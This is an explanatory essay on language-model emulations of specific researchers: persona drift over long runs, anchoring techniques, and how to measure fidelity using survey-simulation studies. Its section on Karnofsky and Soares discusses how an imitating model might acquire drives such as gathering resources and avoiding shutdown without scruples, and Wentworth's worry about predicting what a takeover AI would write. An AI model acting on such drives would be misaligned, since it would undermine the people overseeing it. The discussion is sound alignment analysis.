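# Keeping a simulated person faithful over long use: re-inserted text, retrieval, activation steering, consultation and repeated runs

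## Language models that stand in for a particular researcher

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. Much of that text records the words of particular people, so the model can also continue a document in the manner of one of them. An *emulation* is a language model set up to answer and reason as one real person would. That person is the *original*.

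People who want emulations mostly want more of someone's judgment than one lifetime can supply. An emulation of a trusted researcher could run faster than real time, without sleeping or retiring, and thousands of copies could work on different problems at once. The idea is especially popular in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because few people do that work and many of them think time is short. Outside that field, *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes models that each emulate a single user's values and preferences, so that the user decides what is worth doing and the emulations do it.

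A *run* is one continuous use of an emulation, from a fresh start to its end. A single run on a research problem may take hundreds of steps, and emulations tend to become less like the original researcher along the way. This change is called *drift* if the original would not have changed that way in the same situation. An *anchor* is any technique for keeping an emulation faithful to its original.

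### What an emulation is made of

The **context window** is the text that a model can refer to while it generates more. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The instructions, the research problem and everything the emulation has written so far in a run must all fit in the same window.

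The **system prompt** is text that a developer places at the start of the window to set the model's role and rules. It usually contains the **persona description**, an account of the person to emulate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a complete one for Charles Darwin, about a hundred words long. It gives the model a setting (Victorian England, around 1882), a manner (careful, modest, hedging on speculation), a list of subjects, a limit on knowledge (no Mendelian genetics, no DNA) and an order never to break character. This is enough to make a model sound like Darwin, but it offers very little on how he would choose between two explanations of the same observation about barnacles.

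The **written corpus** is the writing the original person has left, such as articles, posts, letters and notes. It is often too big for a model's context window. When the writer Alexey Turchin built a self-emulation in 2024, his file of main facts came to about 300,000 tokens and his file of long-term memories, mostly diaries, to about 800,000. Many of the models then available had context windows of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. *Sideloading* (Turchin, 2024) therefore recommends putting the most predictive facts in the prompt and leaving the rest in a searchable store.

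**Fine-tuning** is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of texts. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produces, so its effect lasts from one run to the next, whereas a prompt works only while it is in the window. AI companies use fine-tuning to produce the *default assistant*, the helpful character that a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it a persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in their first training, and that later training brings out and refines the assistant.

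An emulation built on a chat model therefore starts from a model that already leans towards a different character. Gwern blames that later training for chatbots' failure to write like Gwern even with 100,000 tokens of Gwern's prose in the context window, and thinks GPT-3 in 2020 captured the style better than GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026. This is one person's impression, though Gwern is the person best placed to judge.

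**Activations** are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, to make each prediction. They depend on the text in the context window, whereas the weights stay fixed during an ordinary run. Researchers can read activations and change them mid-computation. By comparing activations on examples with and without a trait, they can find a pattern that goes with the trait. Qureshi, writing about a podcast interview on this research, likens the pattern to an internal dial for turning the trait up or down.

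### Wentworth's case for imitation, and its limit

The simplest argument for emulating alignment researchers comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth. Wentworth argues that the emulations will do no worse than the researchers would have done, and may do better if they run faster than real time. Imitation is also easy to train for, and a model that imitates people well is about as safe as they are. Wentworth assumes for the argument that training does not leave the model with some hidden aim of its own. Wentworth calls this easily the best of the "dumb alignment ideas".

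Ideally, a computer would simulate the researchers' actual minds for many years in a calm, research-friendly setting. In practice, people have a text predictor, and might ask it for a Wentworth post from the year 2050. A useful post would need new ideas, so the model must extrapolate well beyond its training text. If it extrapolates badly, the post is worthless. If it extrapolates very well, it may predict that a powerful AI will have taken over by 2050, and produce what such an AI would write under Wentworth's name. Nobody knows how wide the range is between these two failures. In Wentworth's view, a prompt can't simply place the researcher in a safer world, because all the training text comes from this one. Asking for work from the near future is safer than asking for work from decades ahead, but it yields less.

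Wentworth measures the limit of imitation in bits. If humanity's chance of a good outcome on its present course is *p*, it needs log₂(1/*p*) bits of improvement, which is 5 bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about 20 for 1 in a million. The more bits it needs, the less the useful writing resembles existing writing, so imitation helps most when the problem is already close to solved.

One reader objected that this conflates how unlikely a world the model has to imagine with how much work it has to do there. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days, for example, is extremely unlikely but easy to write about. The distinction seems right, but a new research result, unlike the weather, takes work to find, and in this scheme the model has to do that work. Another reader thought the distance would matter less if the model could occasionally consult the real researcher.

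Wentworth still thinks the idea could be useful. If someone suddenly has a superhuman text predictor and no time to wait, Wentworth advises asking it for future alignment research, starting with dates not far ahead, and reading the output before asking for more.

### Karnofsky and Soares on an AI that acts like Alice

In late 2022, while drafting a series of essays on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky argued at length with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about whether imitation can reach that far and stay safe. Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed in full.

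They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and stipulated that training on text had given it the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's work. A small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), perhaps ten episodes, then trains it only to act exactly as one particular researcher would. Karnofsky picked this set-up because it is near the safe end of what developers might try, since the model isn't rewarded for ambition or superhuman results.

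The danger they had in mind combines raw power with two other things. The first is a set of drives called convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gathering resources, keeping options open and avoiding being switched off, which are useful for almost any goal. The second is a lack of scruple, meaning only that the system does not reliably avoid actions its makers would at once recognise as dangerous and unintended. A human researcher has some of these drives but also has scruples, so both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation should be safe.

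Soares doubted that training would produce a model that could stand in for a particular researcher. A model trained to predict Alice, a hypothetical researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, would first improve by learning simple regularities, such as that she says blue when asked for her favourite colour, or that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. Once it had learned these, it could improve further only by predicting Alice in situations with no precedent, such as when she has decoded every neuron in a network and must work out how they fit together.

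Soares saw two possibilities here. The model may learn the general methods Alice relies on when she is stuck, such as reconsidering what she is really after, getting into a position with more options, and clearing away obstacles. These methods serve any goal, and once the model is working beyond its training, nothing guarantees that it will use them for Alice's. Or the model may fail to learn them and take steps that resemble Alice's but aren't the ones she would take, such as decoding the first neuron again or writing at length about what she has done so far. Karnofsky calls this "failure via ambling around" in his write-up.

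The argument also depends on scruples being harder to learn than drives, which Soares believed for several reasons. Human writing has many examples of people pursuing goals but fewer that show exactly what they would refuse to do. Alice's good behaviour also has too many possible explanations. Even if she secretly wanted to conquer the world, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor plan. A model could therefore predict her behaviour correctly while being quite wrong about her motives. And when the model faces unfamiliar situations, a flaw in its drives tends to get corrected because it slows the model's progress, whereas a flaw in its scruples does not slow it.

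Karnofsky thought all this possible but much less likely than Soares did. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to give a system minimal scruples that rule out egregious acts. He also thought a system could be unintelligent in many respects, never re-examine its own aims, and still do very good alignment work. Soares put his confidence at around 85 percent. He based this on imagining how training might unfold, and admitted that the steps in these scenarios were invented and hard to judge. Karnofsky allowed that someone who had thought about it in far more detail might reach 70 percent, but he did not trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed.

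A reader who later reviewed the post found neither case conclusive. The reviewer also questioned the point on which the two men agreed, arguing that plenty of people would misuse unlimited power, so accuracy alone does not make a copy of a person safe. This also weakens Wentworth's argument, at least once the copies can do things that no researcher has ever been able to do.

Karnofsky named something that ought to change Soares's mind: AI systems trained by roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many ways, doing alignment research that pushes past the frontier without disaster. The automated alignment researchers reported in 2026 are only indirect evidence on this, and they are not emulations. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared 28 human researchers with general Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which worked to improve benchmark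 scores on known failures such as deception and had no named person to imitate.

### How close emulated researchers have come

Published tests of emulated researchers have produced results much closer to ambling than to Soares's other outcome. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from the papers of 217 AI researchers. A model receives a researcher's earlier papers and must reason through a problem from that researcher's most recent topic, which the earlier papers do not cover. Three senior doctoral students graded 100 outputs per condition and judged that the researcher's way of thinking had carried over in 2 percent of cases for GPT-5.1 and in none for Qwen-3-235B. They classed most of the rest as either simple imitation of the researcher's past work or a failed attempt at something deeper.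 The graders agreed with one another only moderately, and both models are now old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

In the same study, a grading model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each output matched what the researcher had written. Outputs scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher when the model was given the right person's papers than when it was given those of a random other researcher. But all four main models scored slightly higher still with no papers at all. On this measure, another researcher's papers made the outputs worse, and the right person's papers did roughly as well as none.

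Easier tasks give better results. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system that builds a searchable memory and a persona from a scientist's publications, was tested on picking which of ten papers the scientist wrote next. Across 200 scientists, it was right about half the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The same language models were right 37 to 42 percent of the time without any memory system, so much of that accuracy must be possible without a detailed model of the scientist. Turchin graded the 2024 self-emulation after about a month's work and gave it 70 percent for facts, 20 percent for style and personality, and close to zero for new insights.

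### Five anchors, and Alice at step 200

These tests measure an emulation near the start of a run. Over a long one, five kinds of anchor are on offer:

- Repeating the persona text puts the description of the original back into the window at intervals, so that it does not get buried under newer material.
- Retrieval searches the original's writings for passages that bear on the current step and adds them to the window.
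- Activation steering changes the model's activations as it computes, pushing them along a *persona direction*, a line along which a trait or character grows stronger.
- Consultation pauses the run and asks the living person for an answer or a correction.
- Combining runs starts the emulation several times afresh and pools the results, so that random errors partly cancel.

Most experiments with these techniques have used simulated students, survey respondents, autobiographers or default assistants. Very few have used an emulated researcher.

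An invented continuation of Alice's story shows what an anchor has to achieve. Her emulation is trying to find out why a small network gets one kind of addition wrong. By step 60 it has attributed the error to a group of neurons that loses the carried digit. At step 200 it still writes like Alice, in short, dry sentences with numbered objections, and it calls an odd result "suspicious", never "interesting". A grader who compares this page with the persona description, or with step 10, finds nothing wrong. This is *surface consistency*, which means that the writing keeps sounding like the same character.

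The real Alice, however, has a habit that the description omits: she throws out an explanation once it has needed two patches. The emulation's explanation has needed five, and at step 200 the emulation is adding a sixth. Whether to go on is the question that matters at this point in the work, and the emulation answers it differently from Alice, so it lacks *fidelity*. Comparing the emulation with itself would not reveal this. Somebody has to ask Alice, or look at how she handled a similar case in work that the emulation has never seen. To restore fidelity, an anchor has to get the emulation to start again, which it will not do if it only reinforces the dry sentences.

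## Consistency, fidelity and how to tell them apart

At step 200, Alice's emulation matched its description and its earlier pages but not Alice herself. Measuring this gap requires definitions of consistency and fidelity that are precise enough to compute.

*Surface consistency* is the share of questions that the emulation answers the same way when asked twice, either at different points in a run or in separate runs. A variant compares its answers with the persona description instead. *Fidelity* is the share of the same questions on which the emulation's answer agrees with the original's. Some of the questions must be ones that the emulation's material doesn't cover, because an emulation is only needed for answers people don't already have. When answers lie on a scale, a distance or a correlation replaces the share.

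### Steadier than the original

An emulation that always gives the average person's answer never contradicts itself, but it is unfaithful to almost everyone. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Their main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and attitudes. An emulation that gave everyone the most common answer in the sample would be perfectly consistent, but it would match a participant on only 59.3 percent of these questions.

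Real people are less consistent. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. Some had changed their minds, and others were presumably wavering between two options or reading the question differently. An emulation that behaved like one of them would contradict itself about as often, which would lower its score on a consistency check.

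Park and colleagues ran simulations of 200 participants twice with identical settings. The interview-based simulations repeated their survey answers 96 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the participants themselves. The figures were 92 and 58 percent for personality questions, and 89 and 53 percent for five economic games played for money. Yet across the full sample, interview-based simulations matched the participants' actual survey answers only 69.4 percent of the time. An anchor that raised the simulations' self-agreement from 96 to 100 percent would make their consistency less like the participants'.

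A simulation can also answer like the person without sounding like them. Park and colleagues had a model turn the interview transcripts into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's own wording. Survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, which an invented character can also have. Brunet argues that over a long period, a copy should match the range of things the person might have done, each with the right probability, rather than the one course the person actually took. This seems the right standard for a long run. If Alice could start the same project twice from the same morning, the two attempts would differ by step 200, and an emulation that followed either of them could be faithful. Real people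 can't be restarted this way, so experimenters mostly ask them the same question on two occasions as a substitute.

### The four parts of an answer

An emulation can also match its original for reasons that have nothing to do with the original. Alice thinks surprising results should be repeated, but so does nearly every other researcher. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate such matches from real knowledge of the person by splitting every answer to a survey question, or item, into four parts:

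answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The *item mean* is the average human answer to the question. The *person signal* is how far above or below average someone tends to answer across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* is the remaining difference specific to this person on this question that would recur if someone asked again. *Noise* is the part that changes from one occasion to the next.

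In this invented example, three researchers rate three statements from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree), and two predictors estimate their ratings. One predicts each statement's mean rating for everybody. The other, the tracker, gets the differences between the researchers exactly right, but its three predictions for each statement are all 2 points too high or all 2 points too low.

| Statement | Alice | Ben | Chloe | Item mean, guessed for all three | Tracker's guesses (Alice, Ben, Chloe) |
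|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a surprising result before building on it | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5, 7, 6 |
| Drop an explanation once it has needed two patches | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10, 5, 6 |
| Small networks are a good guide to large ones | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Average error | | | | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Alice rated the second statement 8, which is 3 points above the item mean of 5. Her three ratings are on average 1 point above the item means, so 1 of the 3 points is person signal. The other 2 are particular to this statement. They would be pure person-by-item signal if she gave it an 8 every time she was asked, but some of the 2 would be noise if she said 7 next month.

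A common way to score simulated people is to divide the average error by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1. On this measure the item mean scores 87 percent and the tracker 80 percent. The item mean scores higher, even though it uses no information about Alice, because people mostly answer near the average, so predicting the average produces small errors. But only the tracker can show whether Alice, rather than Ben, would drop the patched explanation.

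This way of scoring is still in use. In *Mind the Gaps*, a paper from a company that sells audience simulations, Dahiya (2026) calls it the settled measure of individual fidelity. Dahiya concedes, though, that a model can score well on it even if its simulated people answer too much alike. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each person's own answers across several questions, and none of the six checked whether guessing the average answer to each question would have done as well.

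### How much of the person the models recovered

The Megastudy, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compared simulated people's answers with those of the real people. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions for a dataset called Twin-2K-500. The team gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and asked it to respond as that person. The team then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part.

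The simulations scored 0.748 on the average-error measure when the model received the full record of 500 answers, 0.746 when it received only 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 when it received nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. Correlations across people, calculated one outcome at a time, differed more, from 0.197 with the full record to 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with nothing. The 500 answers therefore helped the model tell people apart slightly better, but they barely changed the average-error score.

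Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed the predictions from the Megastudy and three other datasets: Twin-2K-500 itself, ANES (a survey on the 2016 American election) and SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments). Their main measure, de-meaned R², subtracts the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then takes the squared correlation between the remainders. A predictor that guesses the average answer for everyone gets no credit, because nothing is left after the subtraction.

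| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The definition of accuracy varies between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In every row, the item mean is more accurate than the model. De-meaned R² is a little harsh on the models because it also penalises errors in predicting the average. Without that penalty, the Megastudy figure is still low, rising from 4.4 to 5.7 percent.

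Part of what the models missed was noise, which nobody could have predicted. Twin-2K-500 lets us estimate the amount of noise because its participants answered some questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. On the 49 questions that suited the analysis, 61.2 percent of the variation around the item means was stable and 38.8 percent was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 percentage points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 of person signal.

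These people therefore differed mostly in how they answered particular questions, and hardly at all in a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never received, recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, so this signal is fairly predictable if the person has already been asked the question.

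The model did much better when its material was closely related to the question. It recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on ten items about which policies the participants supported. On the 29 items outside that task it recovered 0.4 points, although people's own answers had about as much stable signal in both sets.

Ahn and colleagues don't settle whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. They also fit a simple regression to the same records, and it reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3 percent for the model. So the records contain more information than the model extracted. But the regression could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, and no such answers are available when emulating a researcher on a new problem.

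More information about the person helped somewhat. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² was 0.1 percent with no information, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. Step-by-step reasoning and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than 4.4 percent. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may well score higher.

### Fine-tuning restored the spread but not the people

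Untuned models' answers vary too little from one simulated person to the next. In the Megastudy, the spread of GPT-4.1's answers to a question was typically 63 percent of the human spread. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread rose to 93 percent. Someone who saw only charts of the answers would conclude that fine-tuning had fixed the problem.

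The fine-tuned model captured less information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found that its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points, out of an estimated 48 available. In Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points after light fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini. The Megastudy model got slightly better at recovering the person signal, but its typical error in predicting the average answer to each question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

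Spread and individual fidelity can move in opposite directions because spread doesn't depend on who gives which answer. If Alice's and Ben's simulated answers were swapped on every question, the spread would stay the same but both predictions would become wrong. Similarly, after fine-tuning, an emulation of Alice as a researcher might disagree with the field as often and as sharply as she does, but on different points. Readers would then find it much more like a real person with her own views than before, even though it predicted Alice's views less accurately. No one has run this experiment on a researcher, so I am extrapolating from survey respondents.

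Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on people outside the training set rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. When the model had only demographics, fine-tuning brought it to 62.2 percent. For each question, the model could learn from about 800 people's answers how certain kinds of life story go with certain responses. Peng and colleagues' model had to apply what it had learned to new questions, as an emulated researcher must.

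### What the 85 percent is a percentage of

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study became known for the claim that its simulations were 85 percent accurate. That figure is the simulations' agreement with the participants divided by the participants' agreement with themselves two weeks later, not the percentage of answers the simulations got right.

The simulations drew on a voice interview of about two hours that an AI interviewer conducted with each participant. It covered the person's life story, work, health, money and politics, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. A language model received the transcript and answered the survey as that person. The latest version of the paper drops 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words. On the remaining 150, the results were:

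| Basis for the answers | Matches the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

All the simulations in this table used Claude Opus 5.5. The ratio for interviews is 0.88, or 0.92 with survey answers added. With the older GPT-4o, the ratio for interviews is 0.83.

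Dividing by the retest is reasonable, since a simulation shouldn't be expected to predict answers the person would not have repeated. But giving everyone the most common answer already scores 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75 percent. If that guess counts as 0 and the participants' own consistency as 1, the interview simulations score 0.50 and the combined ones 0.67. The self-written paragraph, the closest thing in the table to an ordinary persona description, scores 0.02.

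Twin-2K-500 is a more extreme case. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the dataset's original evaluation, the model reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy, while the item mean reached 92.6 percent.

The *retest ceiling* is the highest score a predictor could get, given that people's answers vary between occasions. When scoring counts exact matches, people's agreement with themselves is a convenient benchmark, but a predictor can exceed it. Someone who says "agree" on 80 percent of occasions and "disagree" on the rest will match their own earlier answer 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas a predictor that always says "agree" will match it 80 percent of the time.

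The ceiling on de-meaned R² is exact if the noise is unrelated to the predictions. If a share *s* of the variation is stable, perfect predictions of the stable part would score *s*, which is 61.2 percent in Twin-2K-500. Using a person's earlier answer as the prediction would score only *s*², about 37 percent, because that answer is noisy too. The model scores 5.3 percent, far below both.

Park and colleagues' simulations beat the impersonal guess by 10 points or more, while all four models in Ahn and colleagues' table lost to it. A newer model explains only part of this difference, since GPT-4o also beat the guess, with 65.6 percent. The two studies also score answers differently, one by exact matches and the other mostly by distance. But how closely the material relates to the questions probably matters a good deal too. By Park and colleagues' count, participants stated the answers to about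 a tenth of their survey questions in the interview, and stated or implied the answers to 41 percent. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability benefits for 17 years has implied that they don't have a supervisor at work.

The interview covered about 70 percent of the questions on facts and behaviour but only about 25 percent of those on political and moral attitudes. The simulations still did 5 points better than ones based on demographics when the interview neither gave nor clearly implied an answer, so they were doing more than looking up answers in the interview.

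The simulations did worse on the economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. Participants had not said in their interviews how they would play. Simulations built from interviews or surveys predicted the choices no better than the sample average did. Within each game, the correlation between participants' choices and those of their interview-based simulations averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart.

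### From survey answers to research judgment

All these participants were members of the public answering short questions. Research judgment differs in ways that could make it harder or easier to emulate.

A survey supplies the options, but when Alice is stuck, she has to think of them herself, and deciding which question to ask is often the hardest part. The benchmark by Gu and colleagues is closer to her situation, and the emulations did very badly on it. Surveys also provide little evidence about long runs. Park and colleagues put at most four questions in each prompt, so their results apply to a simulation that has just started.

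Most survey questions about attitudes have no right answer, but research questions often do. If the emulation keeps an explanation that Alice would have dropped, and the explanation turns out to be true, the emulation has done better research but been less faithful to her. A fidelity measure counts this as an error, which is appropriate for people who trust Alice's judgment and want more of it, but not for people who only want the problem solved.

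The 61.2 percent figure may not apply to a researcher either. Her views within her own field may be firmer than a stranger's rating of a policy. But she is supposed to change them when evidence comes in, and those changes would look like noise in a retest four weeks later.

A researcher may leave a hundred times more text than a two-hour interview yields, much of it about the subject people want her judgment on. This is the best reason to expect more from emulated researchers than from simulated respondents. But quantity alone may not help much. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Relevance seems to matter more, judging by the policy items in Twin-2K-500, and few researchers have written down what they do after the second patch.

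### Three checks for every anchor

The following sections apply the same three checks to each anchor where the evidence allows. All three are most useful late in a run, because an emulation that is faithful at step 1 may not be at step 200.

A *held-out test* uses answers or writings by the original person that the emulation has never received. Without one, evaluators can mistake the emulation's memory for judgment. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments in SocSci210. Its de-meaned R² was 7.6 percent on those experiments and 0.7 percent on the other 40, where an untuned model scored 1.8 percent.

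When the simulated person is a published researcher, leaving a paper out of the prompt is not enough to make it a fair test, because the language model may have been trained on it. Peng and colleagues saw something similar with a well-known experiment on default options. Their simulated people strongly preferred the default in a classic version of the experiment but showed no such preference in a version the team had newly designed. The safest test material is unpublished or newer than the model.

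A *wrong-person control* applies the same technique with somebody else's material. Suppose an anchor feeds passages from Alice's notes to the emulation, and its answers become more like hers. The passages may have conveyed her judgment, or they may just have pointed the model to the topic, in which case notes from Ben, who works in the same field, would have helped as much. Running the emulation again with Ben's notes, and still scoring it against Alice, shows which explanation is more likely. Ben has to work in Alice's field because notes from an unrelated field wouldn't cover the topic, and almost any gain from Alice's notes would then seem to come from her judgment.

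Ahn and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the Megastudy by reassigning each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, 10,000 times. De-meaned R² fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.036 percent, so the model's slight ability to predict how these people differed came from their own records.

An *impersonal baseline* is the score of a predictor that knows nothing about the original. In surveys, this predictor gives the item mean or the most common answer. Nobody has collected average answers to the questions that come up at step 200 of a research project, so the nearest substitute is the same language model with no persona, asked what a good researcher would do next. Good researchers often agree, so its answers will often match Alice's, and the informative cases are those where they differ.

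Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 participants with the actual people and with a simulation of nobody in particular. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the actual person 73 percent of the time.

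An anchor can beat the wrong-person control and still not beat the impersonal baseline. In Gu and colleagues' benchmark, providing the right researcher's papers worked better than providing a random researcher's, but slightly worse than providing none.

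## What drift is and what causes it

Drift is defined relative to the original person, not the emulation's first step, because people change too. After 200 steps on one problem, the real Alice would have dropped some ideas and picked up others, and she might distrust a method she liked at the start. An emulation whose views haven't changed at all by step 200 is probably unfaithful.

### Alice, a vampire and Darwin

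Suppose an experiment at step 90 contradicts the emulation's explanation of the addition error, and the emulation gives up that explanation. Alice can read the log and say whether she would have done the same. The change is legitimate development if she would have, and drift if she would have kept the explanation and looked for a mistake in the experiment. An emulation can also be unfaithful because it has not changed, as was the one adding a sixth patch at step 200.

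Some changes count as drift no matter what the original person might say. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had language models play fictional characters through long conversations. One model, Gemma 3 27B, played the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt through 102 rounds of interview questions about his childhood, hobbies and hopes. When the researchers then asked what kind of drug crack is, the model replied that it was programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant, although the interview had given Lestat no reason to become one.

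In other cases nobody can apply the definition. An emulation of Charles Darwin might read Gregor Mendel's paper on peas and abandon pangenesis, Darwin's own theory of heredity. Darwin might have done the same, or he might have found a way to keep both. He died in 1882, well before most biologists noticed Mendel's work, so we can't ask him. The difficulty is milder when the original person is alive. Alice can read the log, but she hasn't spent 200 steps on the problem herself, and she may already know how it turned out. If the decision was close, she might have gone either way, and then we can say at most that a change would have been unlikely for her.

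Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing traits that ought to stay fixed, such as replying in French, being sarcastic or being a vampire. This makes drift easy to measure, but they then count every departure from the description as drift. Their scores mainly measure surface consistency, and none of the experiments in this section used an emulated researcher.

### Four sources of error

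An emulation can depart from its original for four quite different reasons, and an anchor that works on one may do nothing about another.

| Source of error | How it might look in Alice's emulation | Anchors that could in principle act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The persona text loses influence as the context grows | It stops numbering its objections | Repeating the text; steering, which works whatever is in the window |
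| The conversation and the default assistant pull the model toward themselves | It starts praising its collaborators' ideas | Steering away from the assistant; consultation; to some extent, repeating the text |
| Sampling adds random variation | It happens to blame the wrong neurons at step 60, and builds on that | Combining runs; consultation |
| Nobody supplied some of the information | It doesn't know that she stops at two patches | Retrieval, if she wrote it down; consultation, if she didn't |

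Long use also exposes information that was missing from the persona description from the first step, though this is not drift in the strict sense. The description tends to cover the early steps of a run, such as how Alice sets up an experiment, while later steps depend on habits that nobody thought to mention. Repeating the description cannot supply those habits, and neither can combining runs, because a hundred runs that all lack the two-patch rule will mostly go on to a sixth patch.

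Information can also disappear between the description and the model. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a system that compresses a backstory of about 200 tokens into a list of 384 numbers. The compressed version tended to keep broad traits, such as political orientation, and lose finer ones, such as a particular money worry.

Random variation arises because a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same starting point therefore soon differ. Two attempts by Alice would differ as well, so variation is an error only when the emulation strays in ways she wouldn't. A long run gives it many opportunities to do so. If each step had an independent 99 percent chance of being acceptable to Alice, the chance of 200 acceptable steps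 in a row would be only 13 percent. A slip also stays in the context window, where the emulation treats it as an established result.

### How the persona text loses influence

The standard account of fading comes from an experiment on models that are now old. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, for example an instruction always to reply in French. To test a given round, they went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, and scored the reply with a short program. For the French prompt, the score was how likely the reply was to be in French.

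In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on, and the decline was already significant within the eight rounds. The copy also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. It still drifted when the partner had no persona, so the drift did not depend on picking up the partner's prompt.

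Li and colleagues looked for the cause in *attention*, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. Before the model produces a token, the following happens:

1. In every layer, many small units called attention heads each compare the newest token with all the tokens in the window, and give each one a score.
2. A function called softmax turns a head's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
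3. The head takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens and passes it on.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

Because the weights add up to 1, any weight that new text in the window gains must come from the text before it. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt's tokens and called the total π. They tracked π over 12 conversations in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next, after the partner's message came in. They called this *attention decay*.

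*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) attributes the decay to length alone. If a head spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would be the prompt's length divided by the total length of the text in the window. A persona description of 1,000 tokens would then get 10 percent of the attention when the window holds 10,000 tokens, and 1 percent when it holds 100,000. But if length were the only cause, π should also fall while the model writes its own replies, and in Li and colleagues' measurements it hardly did. The decay seems to depend on who wrote the added text as well as how much of it there is.

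Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this. They prove, for a highly simplified model, that text the model generates stays close to the directions set by its prompt, whereas text from outside can point in any direction and so dilutes the prompt. If that holds in real models, an emulated researcher is at risk of drift, because much of a long research run consists of outside text such as files, error messages and search results.

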